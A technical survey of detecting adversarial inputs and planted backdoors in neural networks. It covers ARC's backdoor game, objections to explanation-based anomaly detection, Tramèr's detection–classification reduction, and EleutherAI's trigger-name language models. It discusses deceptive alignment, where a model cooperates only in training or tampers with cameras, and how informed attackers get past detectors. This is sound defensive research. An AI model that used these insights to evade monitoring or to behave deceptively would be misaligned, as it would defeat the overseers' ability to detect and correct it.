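One problem is that a cleanly trained network has no original version to compare it with. The best substitute for $f$ might be a perfect classifier that gives the answers people would give, but every ordinary mistake would then count as a disagreement. The CIFAR-10 network of Ilyas and colleagues was wrong on 4.7% of test images, so ε would be at least about 0.047, and each copy could train on only four pictures under the $1/(5\varepsilon)$ rule. The perfect classifier might also lie outside the set of functions that the network's architecture can compute.

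The input is not random either. In the game, the trigger is drawn at random and the attacker then has to fit a function to it. Someone making an adversarial example starts with a fixed network and searches for an input on which it fails. The guarantee for the copies is an average over random inputs, so it does not cover an input selected because networks get it wrong.

Retrained copies would probably repeat many of the errors, because adversarial examples transfer between networks. In Nakkiran's experiment, about half of the errors from an ordinary attack carried over to a newly trained network. The defender trains the copies on the attacked network's outputs, which could make them even more similar to that network. Whenever most of the copies share the error, the vote matches the network's output and the defender accepts the input.

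The vote should work better on errors specific to one network. Nakkiran's special perturbations almost never fooled a new network, so a vote of retrained copies would expose nearly all of them. But Crawford and colleagues found hardly any such errors at the usual perturbation budget. An attacker who knows about the vote could also train copies and search for an input that fools them all. In the game, knowing the defender's method helps the attacker much less, because the trigger is still random.

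Backdoors planted by poisoning don't fit the game perfectly either. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) found that perturbations other than the planted trigger also activate them, and that these alternatives still work after the network unlearns the known trigger. A poisoned network therefore has a region of triggers, whereas the altered function in the game differs on a single input. The paper leaves open whether the alternative triggers transfer between models as adversarial examples do. If they don't, copies trained on clean inputs could help detect them.

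The method that samples a nearby function may be more promising for natural weaknesses. Christiano and colleagues express some hope that it could detect "backdoors" in the original function itself. But it would detect an adversarial example only if enough nearby functions classify that input correctly. Since one perturbation can work on many separately trained networks, the defender would probably have to sample functions that ordinary training tends not to produce.

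### Training in the attacker's place

ARC is interested in backdoors because of deceptive alignment, the possibility that an advanced AI system learns to cooperate only when there are subtle cues that it is in training. In the analogy, $\mathcal D$ is the training data, $f$ is a fully cooperative model, $f^*$ is the deceptive one, and $x^*$ is an input on which it does not cooperate. Ordinary training takes the attacker's place. Run-time detection suits this case because the developers can monitor the model while people use it.

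A small ε is also plausible, because if the two models differed often on the training data, training would probably correct the bad behaviour.

Christiano and colleagues identify the random trigger as the flaw in the analogy. The bad behaviour would have to arise from the model's architecture and training data, because nobody draws a random input and then trains a model to misbehave on it. Natural adversarial examples also arise without a randomly chosen trigger, so they are a useful test of defences that rely on the trigger being random.

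Christiano and colleagues find retraining and voting unsatisfying as a defence against deceptive alignment. The defence may work only because fresh samples usually miss a random trigger. If learning produced a deceptive model the first time, a similar process could produce one again.

The Alignment Research Center has more hope for mechanistic defences. A deceptive model must detect whether it is in training, and a detector that could recognise this computation would not need the trigger to be random. But the Center has few examples of such defences, and the one for decision trees is far simpler than anything a neural network would require.

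The result on circuits is also worrying because, although training is unlikely to produce a punctured key and a cryptographically scrambled program, it could produce a network that is hard to understand in a looser sense. But developers have the training data and can observe the whole training process. In the circuit construction, knowing how the attacker built the function is enough to expose the trigger. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose new versions of the game in which the defender learns more about where the function came from.

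### Matolcsi's objections to detection by explanation

ARC's broader plan is to detect anomalies by explaining a model's behaviour. *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the work into three steps: defining formally what counts as an explanation, finding explanations for important behaviours, and checking whether a particular instance of a behaviour happens for the reason the explanation gives. ARC considered all three very difficult and saw the second as the main technical risk.

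David Matolcsi worked on this plan at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left sceptical. One of his main concerns in his series of posts *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) is that some facts about a model have no explanation inside it. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words occur together in its training data, and a detector has to treat this as a brute fact. But if it also treats "the model behaves nicely when asked to" as a brute fact, it explains nothing that matters for safety. Matolcsi did not see how to decide which facts can be left unexplained.

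A researcher who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that the plan had changed. ARC now wants to explain everything that happens within a purely computational system and to treat only facts about the outside data as given. It prefers the simplest such facts, whereas "the model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself. The researcher also conceded that ARC has not yet tested how to separate facts about the data from facts about the model, but expects to do so once it can explain networks in purely computational settings.

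Matolcsi's other objections concern the third step, deciding whether a new case has the usual explanation. One scenario uses the diamond in the vault from Christiano's 2022 post. No robber in the trusted examples used nanobots, but a new robber sends a swarm of them, and the AI guarding the vault saves the diamond by building its own swarm. The cameras show the diamond because it is still there, but it stayed there in an entirely new way. Matolcsi doubts that any definition of "the usual reason" would cover this case and still flag an AI that tampered with the cameras. His colleagues agreed that such false alarms would occur but expected them only in more outlandish situations.

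To avoid the problem of defining an anomaly, ARC often considers a simpler task with two models, a slow, trusted one and a fast, untrusted one. An anomaly is any case where the fast model's answer differs from the one the slow model would give. The slow model serves as the clean original function that natural adversarial examples lack, but the detector has to work without running it. Matolcsi gives the example of a strong chess network and an exhaustive search through all possible games. The two often choose the same move, but he can't imagine matching the network's activations to parts of the search to detect a deliberately bad move.

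ARC has also proposed a test that uses the fact that camera tampering is fragile. If one deletes half of an honest guard's actions, the robber may get the diamond, but all the cameras will still show the same scene. If one deletes half of a tampering AI's actions, one camera may show the diamond while another shows an empty vault. Matolcsi considers this a clever idea but sees several difficulties:

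- ARC has no worked-out way to apply the test through explanations, and checking every subset of actions takes exponential time. Twenty actions already have about a million subsets.
- An AI could hire people to do the tampering. Deleting part of that plan might make it fail completely instead of producing an inconsistent picture.
- An honest AI might be protecting the cameras from a robber who is trying to tamper with them. Deleting half of its actions would leave some cameras unprotected, so the test would flag the honest AI.

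Deceptive alignment also makes the usual reason hard to define. A deceptive model might cooperate during training to gain power later, then turn against its developers for the same reason. A broad definition would count both behaviors as normal, while a narrow one would cause false alarms whenever circumstances changed.

Adversarial examples may pose a similar choice. If non-robust features cause a network to classify an altered picture of a panda as a gibbon, a detector using a broad definition would accept the answer, because the network uses the same features to classify ordinary photographs. A detector using a narrower definition could flag the altered picture for its unusual combination of features, but it might also flag unaltered photographs that combine features in a new way.

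## Why detecting adversarial inputs is nearly as hard as classifying them

A detector for adversarial examples has to reject altered pictures that the network would get wrong, while letting ordinary pictures through. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proves that being able to reject a picture makes this task only slightly easier than labelling every altered picture correctly. Anyone with a detector that is reliable for changes up to size ε could use it to build a classifier that is robust to changes up to ε/2, although the classifier would be extremely slow.

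### Fixed attacks and informed attackers

How well a detector works depends heavily on what the attacker knows. In a fixed attack, the attacker runs a standard method against the classifier alone, and the detector has to recognise the resulting inputs. In what researchers usually call an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how the detector works and searches for an input that fools both the classifier and the detector. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified. If the defenders then change the defence, the attacker may adapt to the new version.

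Early detectors did well against fixed attacks. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports a statistical test that needed 10 to 100 samples to confidently flag a set containing adversarial inputs. The paper also reports that a network with an extra output for adversarial inputs either recognised them with over 80% accuracy or forced the attacker to make the perturbation more than 150% larger.

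Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) and defeated all of them by using knowledge of how each one worked. They concluded that the properties researchers had thought intrinsic to adversarial examples were not intrinsic after all. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) therefore advises researchers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works.

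Testing a defence against an informed attack is not enough if the attack is weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got around thirteen published defences of various kinds, even though the developers had already tested them against informed attacks. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, so a standard set of attacks can't replace an informed attacker.

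Recent work more often reports tests against informed attacks. *GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers detectors from one network to another, uses them in its final evaluation. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports strong results on attacks aimed only at the model and examines informed attacks separately.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, trained a second network to check a CIFAR-10 classifier's answers, then attacked both together. When the attack could change each colour value by up to 8/255, the checker's AUROC was about 0.79. About 57% of the attacks that fooled the classifier also got past the checker, which wrongly rejected 5.6% of clean images. They had trained the checker against attacks with this kind of limit. When they instead limited the $\ell_2$ norm of the change to 3.0, about 96% of the attacks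 that fooled the classifier also got past the checker.

### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr treats the classifier and its detector as one function $f$, which returns either a label or $\bot$, meaning that it rejects the input. For a picture $x$ with true label $y$, the function is robust at distance ε if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every altered picture $\hat x$ within ε of $x$, returns either $y$ or $\bot$. Its robust risk is the share of pictures for which this fails:

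$$R^{\varepsilon}(f)=\Pr_{(x,y)}\left[f(x)\ne y \;\text{ or }\; f(\hat x)\notin\{y,\bot\}\text{ for some }\hat x\text{ with }d(x,\hat x)\le\varepsilon\right]$$

A detector that rejects everything has a robust risk of 100%, because it also rejects the unaltered pictures.

The new classifier $g$ must always give a label. It handles an input $\hat x$ as follows:

1. Run $f$ on $\hat x$. If $f$ returns a label, return that label.
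2. If $f$ rejects $\hat x$, search all inputs within ε/2 of $\hat x$ for some $x'$ that $f$ accepts, and return $f(x')$.
3. If there is no such input, return a random label.

Suppose $f$ is robust at distance ε for the picture $x$, and an attacker moves $x$ to some $\hat x$ at most ε/2 away. If $f$ accepts $\hat x$, its label is correct. Otherwise, the search is certain to find an accepted input, because $x$ itself lies within ε/2 of $\hat x$ and $f$ accepts it. The search may return a different input $x'$, but

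$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\le \frac{\varepsilon}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}=\varepsilon$$

so $f$ must either reject $x'$ or label it $y$. Since $f$ accepted $x'$, the label is $y$. The classifier $g$ is therefore robust at distance ε/2 on every picture for which $f$ is robust at distance ε. It is also at least as accurate as $f$ on clean pictures, because it changes only the answers that $f$ refused to give.

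The proof works for any distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality above. Tramèr compares it to error-correcting codes. If a sender repeats each bit five times, a receiver can detect up to four errors, because it takes five to turn 00000 into 11111. But the receiver can correct at most two, by taking the majority. Likewise, a change to an input can be detected as long as it doesn't move the input into the region accepted as another class, but correcting the change requires the input to stay closer to the original.

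Suppose a CIFAR-10 detector is robust for 90% of pictures at 8/255, and an attacker may change each colour value by up to 4/255, so a value of 120 might become 124. The classifier searches from 120 to 128 for this value and does the same for the other 3,071 values. The search includes the original picture, and every picture in it is within 8/255 of the original in each value. For the 90% of pictures on which the detector is robust, every accepted picture in the search therefore has the right label, so the classifier has at least 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. But with nine whole-number settings for each value, there are about $10^{2931}$ pictures to search, and no known shortcut guarantees finding an accepted one.

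At the time, the best CIFAR-10 classifier trained without extra data had a robust accuracy of about 79% at 4/255. Researchers would have been sceptical of a claim that a new classifier reached 90%. A claim that a detector reaches 90% at 8/255 deserves the same scepticism, unless robust classification is much easier when slow computation is allowed.

Tramèr also proves the converse. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, a detector can reject an input whenever another input within ε/2 gets a different label. If the detector accepts $\hat x$, the point halfway between $\hat x$ and the original $x$ gets the same label as $\hat x$. That point is within ε/2 of $x$, so the robust classifier labels it correctly, and the label of $\hat x$ is correct too.

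This detector accepts only pictures on which the classifier is robust, so it rejects some clean ones. A detector built from the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench in April 2026 would have 73.71% robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 16/255, twice the classifier's limit, but its accuracy on clean pictures could also be as low as 73.71%.

### What published detectors implied

Tramèr used the reduction to check 14 published detectors. For each one, he estimated the robust accuracy its results implied, then compared it with that of the best known classifier at half the perturbation budget. When a paper reported separate error rates, he subtracted them all from 100%. One CIFAR-10 detector from 2021 had an ordinary error rate of 5%, a false alarm rate of 20% and a missed attack rate of at most 19% at an $\ell_2$ distance of 4, which implies a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The best known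 classifier at distance 2 reached 10%.

The table gives some of the other comparisons. All budgets are limits on the change to each colour value.

| Test images | Year of detector | Detector's budget ε | Robust accuracy implied by its results | Best known classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2018 | 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2019 | 26/255 | at least 80% | 44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2019 | 4/255 | at least 96% | 85% |
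| CIFAR-10 | 2019 | 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| ImageNet | 2017 | 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |
| ImageNet | 2019 | 2/255 | at least 30% | 55% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the results implied a classifier more robust than any known at the time. The two exceptions are in the table, at 66% and 30%. None of the papers claimed a breakthrough in classification. Tramèr thinks the researchers more likely overestimated their detectors' reliability than made such a breakthrough without noticing, and other researchers had already broken many of the detectors.

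Most of these papers had tested only fixed attacks, but the comparison treats their results as estimates for the worst attack. It therefore shows only that the results probably don't hold for attackers who know about the detector. The measurements could still be correct, and a detector may recognise nearly every input made by someone unaware of it.

The 2021 detector was tested against informed attacks, but its results on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, show that those attacks were too weak. Its error rates implied at least 74% robust accuracy at an $\ell_2$ distance of 8.9, which is much more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class. Within that distance, an attacker could usually turn a 3 into a genuine picture of, say, an 8. The detector would have to accept the new picture as an ordinary 8, which counts as an error because the original was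 a 3, so no detector can be reliable at this distance.

Certified defences come with a proof of robustness, so weak attacks can't inflate their results. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. When these budgets were doubled to 8/255 and 16/255, the figures were 33% and 32%. Tramèr sees this close match as further support for his view that current techniques can detect changes about twice as large as those they can classify correctly. He also says the reduction is less meaningful for certified defences, because slow computation could well help with certification. Given enough time, one could certify any robust classifier by checking every allowed change.

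### What the reduction leaves open

The reduction's main limitation is running time. It doesn't rule out a fast, reliable detector, even if no fast classifier is equally robust. Bubeck and colleagues built learning tasks where finding a robust classifier takes too much computation, but detectors for those tasks might still be easy to find.

Tramèr doubts that slow computation would help much with photographs. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, so the difficulty seems to lie in generalising to new pictures, which may require more data. The reduction adds no training data, only computation when it classifies a picture. People can also recognise slightly altered pictures quickly, so some efficient method must exist. These arguments make a large benefit from slow computation unlikely, but they don't rule it out.

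Robust risk also includes errors that no real attacker could find. In the signed-input task of Garg and colleagues, no efficient attacker can get a wrong label past the signature check, but the exhaustive search in step 2 could find an altered input with a forged signature and return its wrong label. So a detector that is safe only because attacks are hard to compute does not necessarily yield a robust classifier.

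*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) proves an equivalence between detection and mitigation that does preserve running time, without limiting how much the attacker may change the input. In mitigation, the defender computes a corrected answer but may still reject the input. A mitigator becomes a detector if it rejects whenever the corrected answer differs from the model's original one. A detector becomes a mitigator if it returns the original answer whenever it doesn't reject. The result is weaker than it may seem because the mitigator can reject inputs, whereas Tramèr's classifier must always answer.

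Gluch and Goldwasser's equivalence also requires each input to have only one correct answer. When a model generates text, two different answers can both be right, so a disagreement no longer shows that one is wrong. Under strong cryptographic assumptions, they construct a generative task in which a defender can mitigate attacks but cannot detect them.

Researchers have mostly used Tramèr's result to question strong claims about detectors, but it can also help in designing defences. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) applies the converse construction to a learner that sees the unlabelled test inputs, including any altered ones, before it chooses a model. If some classifier in the learner's class is perfectly robust at distance 2ε, earlier theory showed that such a learner could handle changes up to ε. Letting it reject inputs raises the limit to 3ε, although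 the paper's algorithm may fail to find a suitable model. A practical method based on this idea reached 73.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 66.6% for the best earlier result the paper cites. The gain doesn't contradict Tramèr's result, because the learner could use the test inputs to choose its model as well as reject them.

### Backdoor triggers as small changes

Tramèr does not discuss planted backdoors, but the proof seems to apply only to those whose trigger is a small change to an input that the model otherwise classifies correctly. The signature hidden in the lowest bits of a CIFAR-10 image is such a trigger, because it changes no colour value by more than 1/255. A detector that is reliable at 8/255 would have to reject these signed images as well as natural adversarial examples. It could then be used to build a classifier robust at 4/255, even though the underlying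 network has a backdoor.

Detecting only the planted trigger is easier. A detector built for this can let natural adversarial examples through, so the search in step 2 might return one of them with its wrong label. Such a detector therefore doesn't imply a robust classifier. For the same reason, the reduction doesn't conflict with the Alignment Research Center's voting defence, which only has to catch triggers drawn at random. For the signature backdoor, a defender could scramble the lowest bits of each picture and reject the picture if its label changes. Scrambling would destroy a simple signature but rarely change the label of an ordinary picture. An attacker who knows about this defence could hide the signature in higher bits, but that would alter the picture more.

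The argument fails for conspicuous patches such as the Post-it note on a stop sign. Tramèr points out that patch size, measured by the number of adjacent pixels changed, doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, because two small patches in opposite corners don't combine into one small patch. A defender could instead count all changed pixels, wherever they are. But to apply the reduction to a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, the detector would then have to be reliable against every change to any 25 pixels, which is far more than recognising a patch.

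The reduction is not useful for very short triggers. If the trigger is a single pixel, half the allowed change means changing no pixels, so the resulting "robust" classifier is just an ordinary one. The same is true of a single added word, such as the "tomatoes" that flipped the classification of film reviews. A longer phrase allows some change at half the distance, but it may also alter the meaning of the text, and the proof requires the correct label to stay the same.

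The equivalence between detection and mitigation may not extend to backdoors. Gluch and Goldwasser assume an honest trainer and note that it is unclear whether the equivalence holds if the trainer may be the attacker.

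## The same activation-based detectors on adversarial inputs and on planted triggers

Tramèr's reduction implies that a reliable detector for adversarial inputs is nearly as hard to build as a robust classifier, but the argument does not cover conspicuous planted triggers. A detector that uses a network's activations might therefore do better on planted triggers than on adversarial inputs. Experiments with similar detectors on both kinds of input only partly support this, because the results also depend heavily on the trigger and the network.

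### Measuring how far activations lie from normal

A simple detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from a cloud of points while allowing for the cloud's shape. The defender runs the trusted inputs through the network and records the activations of one layer. From these they compute the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which contains the variance of each activation and how strongly each pair varies together. A new input with activations $h$ gets the score

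$$D(h)=\sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)}$$

The inverse of $\Sigma$ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the trusted activations vary little.

Suppose a layer has two neurons. On trusted inputs their activations average 5 and 3, each with a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. One new input gives (7, 5) and another gives (6, 2), so their deviations from the mean are (2, 2) and (1, −1). For a deviation $(a, b)$, the squared distance is

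$$D^2=\frac{a^2-1.6\,ab+b^2}{0.36}$$

This is 4.4 for (7, 5) and 10 for (6, 2), so the distances are 2.1 and 3.2. By Euclidean distance, (6, 2) is closer to the mean (1.4 against 2.8), but it scores higher because its two activations moved in opposite directions, which rarely happens on trusted inputs.

The defender can repeat this for every layer, combine the scores, and flag any input above a chosen threshold. The method needs no examples of anomalous behaviour, but it assumes that an unusual mechanism pushes activations outside the range that trusted inputs produce.

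### Language models that answer wrongly for certain names

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, tested the Mahalanobis detector in 2024 on what it calls "quirky" language models. It fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open language model, on sets of yes-or-no questions about city populations, arithmetic, text sentiment and other subjects. The model learned to answer as accurately as it could if the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice. Names from another group, such as Bob, worked as planted triggers that made the model follow an unreliable rule, which still gave the right answer some of the time.

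In an earlier version of the experiment, every normal prompt said "Alice" and every anomalous one said "Bob". One detector reached a mean AUROC of 0.95, but a detector could achieve this just by responding to the name. The researchers therefore built the trusted prompts from four Alice-like names and the easiest quarter of the questions, and the test prompts from twelve new Alice-like names, twelve new Bob-like names and the hardest quarter. A detector then had to flag the unreliable rule without flagging prompts just because they had new names or harder questions.

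The researchers left out two of the twelve question sets because the model began to overfit before it treated the two kinds of names very differently. On the other ten, the Mahalanobis detector had a mean AUROC of 0.871, the best among methods that score each input separately. But its AUROC was at least 0.988 on seven of those sets, so its average on the other three was at most about 0.6.

On one of these three sets, where the questions are about whether one sentence follows from another, the Mahalanobis detector scored only 0.568, while a different kind of detector scored 0.939. The second detector estimates how much altering the output of each attention head, a component that moves information between words, would change the model's answer. It then looks for unusual effects on the answer instead of unusual activations. On most of the other question sets, however, it did worse than using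 activations directly.

EleutherAI also tried a score computed from a batch of test prompts, without labels showing which are anomalous. It finds a direction in which the test activations vary much more than the trusted ones and gives extra weight to deviations in that direction. This raised the mean AUROC to 0.936.

A calculation with idealised activations shows why a batch can help. Suppose a layer has 4,000 independent, normally distributed activations with variance 1, and the anomalous mechanism shifts them by 5 standard deviations in a single direction. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a normal input is about 4,000, with a standard deviation of about 90, and the shift adds only 25, so the AUROC is about 0.58. A defender who knew the direction and measured only along it would get an AUROC above 0.999. If many inputs in a batch activate the same mechanism, their activations can reveal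 this direction. Adversarial perturbations made separately for each image may not share a direction, so a batch might help less against them.

### Behaviours that no detector caught reliably

EleutherAI had held back another model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, to check its methods, and reported in a follow-up that the detectors again worked well on arithmetic but poorly on every other subject. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* gives the results for each set of questions. The table covers seven of the ten sets and the detectors that score one input at a time, with scores combined across layers.

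| Questions | Mistral, mean of detectors | Mistral, best detector | Llama, mean of detectors | Llama, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
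| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Science | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

Llama never properly learned to answer differently for the two kinds of names on the hemisphere, sentence and science questions, so the detectors had little to detect. It did learn the unreliable rule for population and sentiment questions, but the best detectors reached only 0.58 and 0.74 on these.

The population questions are a flawed test. The correct answer was "true" for all the easy Alice-like examples and for none of the hard ones, so even normal test prompts differed greatly from the trusted ones. This flaw alone does not explain the failure, because the best detector for Mistral reached 0.99 on the same questions. The sentiment questions were less imbalanced, and the detectors still struggled with both models. EleutherAI concluded that a model can develop practically important anomalous behaviour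 that these methods do not reliably detect, and gave the work a lower priority.

The researchers found that detection depended closely on how far apart the two kinds of prompts lay in the model's activations. They measured this separation as

$$S=\frac{\lVert\mu_{\text{Alice}}-\mu_{\text{Bob}}\rVert^2}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}$$

where the numerator is the squared distance between the mean activations for the two kinds of prompts, and the denominator is the total variance of all the test activations. According to the 2025 paper, no detector did well when $S$ was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The idealised layer with 4,000 activations behaves similarly. A shift of 5 standard deviations gives $S \approx 0.006$ and an AUROC of 0.58, while a shift of 20 gives $S \approx 0.1$ and an AUROC above 0.99. Llama's activations were less separated than Mistral's, even though it was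 the more capable model and still changed its answers for certain names.

With the Mahalanobis distance, sparse autoencoders and normalising flows gave results close to those from raw activations. Sparse autoencoders break activations down into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once, and normalising flows transform activations into a simpler distribution. Across question sets and layers, the Mahalanobis scores had a correlation of 0.99 with those of one detector based on sparse autoencoders, but only 0.60 with those of a detector that used estimated effects on the answer. Detectors that all use activations are therefore likely to miss the same cases.

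A high AUROC does not prove that a detector has found the anomalous reasoning. On modular addition, Mistral barely changed its behaviour for Bob-like names, yet the best detector scored 0.999. It may have been responding to the kind of name instead of to a faulty calculation. Consistent with this, the Mahalanobis detector in the 2024 experiments had an AUROC of 0.866 on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer and 0.856 on questions where their answers differ. But the model might also be following Bob's rule when it happens to give the right answer, in which case the detector should flag the prompt.

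### Adversarial images for ordinary and robust classifiers

EleutherAI also ran a small experiment on image classifiers with the same Mahalanobis detector. It distinguished adversarial images from clean ones with an AUROC of around 0.8 on a standard classifier, depending on the layer, but did no better than chance on an adversarially trained one. A method based on estimated effects on the answer did slightly better than chance on the adversarially trained classifier. The researchers did not attack the detectors, so the results don't measure how well they work against an attacker who knows about them.

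The detector may have failed on the robust classifier because adversarial training limits how much a small perturbation can change the classifier's answers, and probably its activations too. If most of the altered images still got the right label, the detector would have had little to find. The perturbations that did fool the classifier may have done so by changing features that people can see, in which case the activations could resemble those of a natural picture that is hard to classify, such as a blurred animal that might be a cat or a dog. The experiment does not test either explanation.

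We also can't tell from the score of 0.8 whether adversarial inputs are easier or harder to detect than planted triggers, because it falls between the near-perfect and near-chance results on the quirky models, and those are language models doing different tasks. A fairer comparison would test both kinds of input on the same image classifiers.

### Four adversarial-example detectors applied to backdoors

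Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models*, made such a comparison. They used four image classifiers with planted backdoors. One reads digits, one reads traffic signs and two recognise faces. Three of them respond to a small white square or a similar patch, while the trigger for the other face classifier is a watermark spread across the whole picture. For adversarial inputs, they used the attack by Carlini and Wagner, which searches for a very small change that produces a wrong answer. They then tried four detectors that other researchers had designed for adversarial examples:

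- Model mutation adds random noise to the network's weights, runs the input through 100 altered copies, and counts how often the answer changes.
- The activation-space method trains a simple classifier on the activations of each layer and checks whether its label for the input changes unexpectedly from one layer to the next.
- Kernel density estimation checks whether the activations in the last hidden layer are close to those of normal inputs with the same predicted label.
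- Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) compares the distances between the input's activations and those of its nearest normal neighbours.

For distances $r_1,\dots,r_k$ to the $k$ nearest neighbours, with $r_k$ the largest, LID is

$$\mathrm{LID}=-\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

For example, distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give a value of 1.7, while distances of 3.7, 3.8, 3.9 and 4 give about 26. The value is high when an input is almost equally far from all its neighbours, which suggests that the input lies outside the group.

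The table shows the AUROC for adversarial inputs, followed by the AUROC for inputs with the planted trigger.

| Detector | Digits | Traffic signs | Faces, square | Faces, watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model mutation | 0.98 / 0.93 | 0.94 / 0.82 | 0.92 / 0.97 | 0.85 / 0.81 |
| Activation space | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.85 / 0.96 | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.95 / 0.96 |
| Kernel density | 0.85 / 1.00 | 0.80 / 0.99 | 0.81 / 1.00 | 0.78 / 0.71 |
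| LID | 0.93 / 0.97 | 0.91 / 0.99 | 0.83 / 0.88 | 0.85 / 0.76 |

The three methods that use activations were designed to detect adversarial inputs, but they detected the small patches at least as well. Kernel density estimation improved most, from around 0.8 on adversarial inputs to nearly 1 on the patches. Planted triggers are not always easier to detect, though, since both kernel density estimation and LID did worse on the watermark than on adversarial inputs.

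Jin and colleagues explain the better results by distance from the decision boundary, where the network's answer changes. An attack that minimizes the change to a picture stops just after crossing the boundary. A planted trigger has to work on nearly every picture, so training places triggered inputs further inside the target class's region. They still lie away from the class's normal members, because the network gives them the label for a different reason.

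The results for model mutation support this explanation. Adding a little noise to the weights changed the model's answers for many adversarial inputs, while its answers for normal and triggered inputs mostly stayed the same. More noise also changed the answers for most normal inputs, but not for triggered ones. The same test can therefore flag an input as adversarial if its answer changes unusually easily, or as triggered if its answer is unusually stable. The defender needs a separate noise level for each check.

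Jin and colleagues found that smoothing an image, reducing its colours or adding random noise often removes an adversarial perturbation but leaves a planted trigger patch working. A detector that relies on the network's output changing after such treatment will therefore miss the trigger.

These AUROCs apply to one fixed attack and a few simple triggers, with detector settings tuned for each set of images. LID works much less well when the attack pushes inputs well past the boundary. The Carlini–Wagner attack has a confidence setting that controls how strongly the network must prefer the wrong label. When Shan and colleagues (2019) raised it from 0 to 50 in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, LID's detection rate fell below 2% on all four of their classifiers. Triggered inputs can also lie far inside the target class, yet LID detected most of them in the earlier comparison. Whether LID detects an input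 therefore depends on which activations lead to the wrong answer as well as on distance from the boundary.

### Whether adversarial perturbations activate a planted trigger

Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, examined those activations directly. A vision transformer divides a picture into patches and computes activations for each one, along with an extra set that gathers information for the final answer. The researchers had full knowledge of each trigger, so they could run the same picture through the network with and without it. For layer $l$, they averaged the difference in activations over many pairs:

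$$r^l=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h^l(x_i\text{ with trigger})-h^l(x_i)\right)$$

To test whether this direction controls the backdoor, they added it to the activations of clean pictures at a single layer. This gave 93.7% of the clean pictures the attacker's label, averaged over 33 backdoored networks. Subtracting the direction from the activations of pictures with the trigger restored the correct label in 53.8% of cases.

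The researchers also changed the weights so that the network could no longer write along this direction. The trigger's success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The main exception was a pattern blended into whole CIFAR-100 images, where the backdoor survived. In most of these networks, then, a single direction was enough to control the planted behaviour. This resembles the separate mechanism that detectors are meant to find, but a real defender would not have the trigger needed to compute the direction.

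The researchers then ran projected gradient descent on clean images with a budget of 8/255 and measured whether the change in activations pointed along the trigger direction. Successful attacks towards the backdoor's target class aligned with the trigger direction in the middle layers for WaNet, which warps the image slightly, and BPP, which reduces the precision of its colour values, but not for a visible patch. There was some similarity in the last layers, but the researchers attribute most of it to adversarial and triggered inputs getting the same label.

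The perturbation budget is a likely reason, because projected gradient descent can imitate a barely visible change to the whole image within 8/255 but cannot produce a bright patch. Even when an attack could use the backdoor, it often changed the prediction in another way. On CIFAR-100, only about 5% of attacks on networks with a patch or WaNet backdoor ended in the target class at the higher poisoning rates, and a similar share ended in each of some other classes. A detector that monitored only the trigger direction would therefore miss most adversarial inputs.

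When attacks started from a picture with the trigger, between 20% and 50% of them ended in the picture's original class, and the change in activations pointed strongly against the trigger direction in the later layers. The change pointed this way even when the picture ended up in a third class, so the attack seems to work partly by switching off the backdoor.

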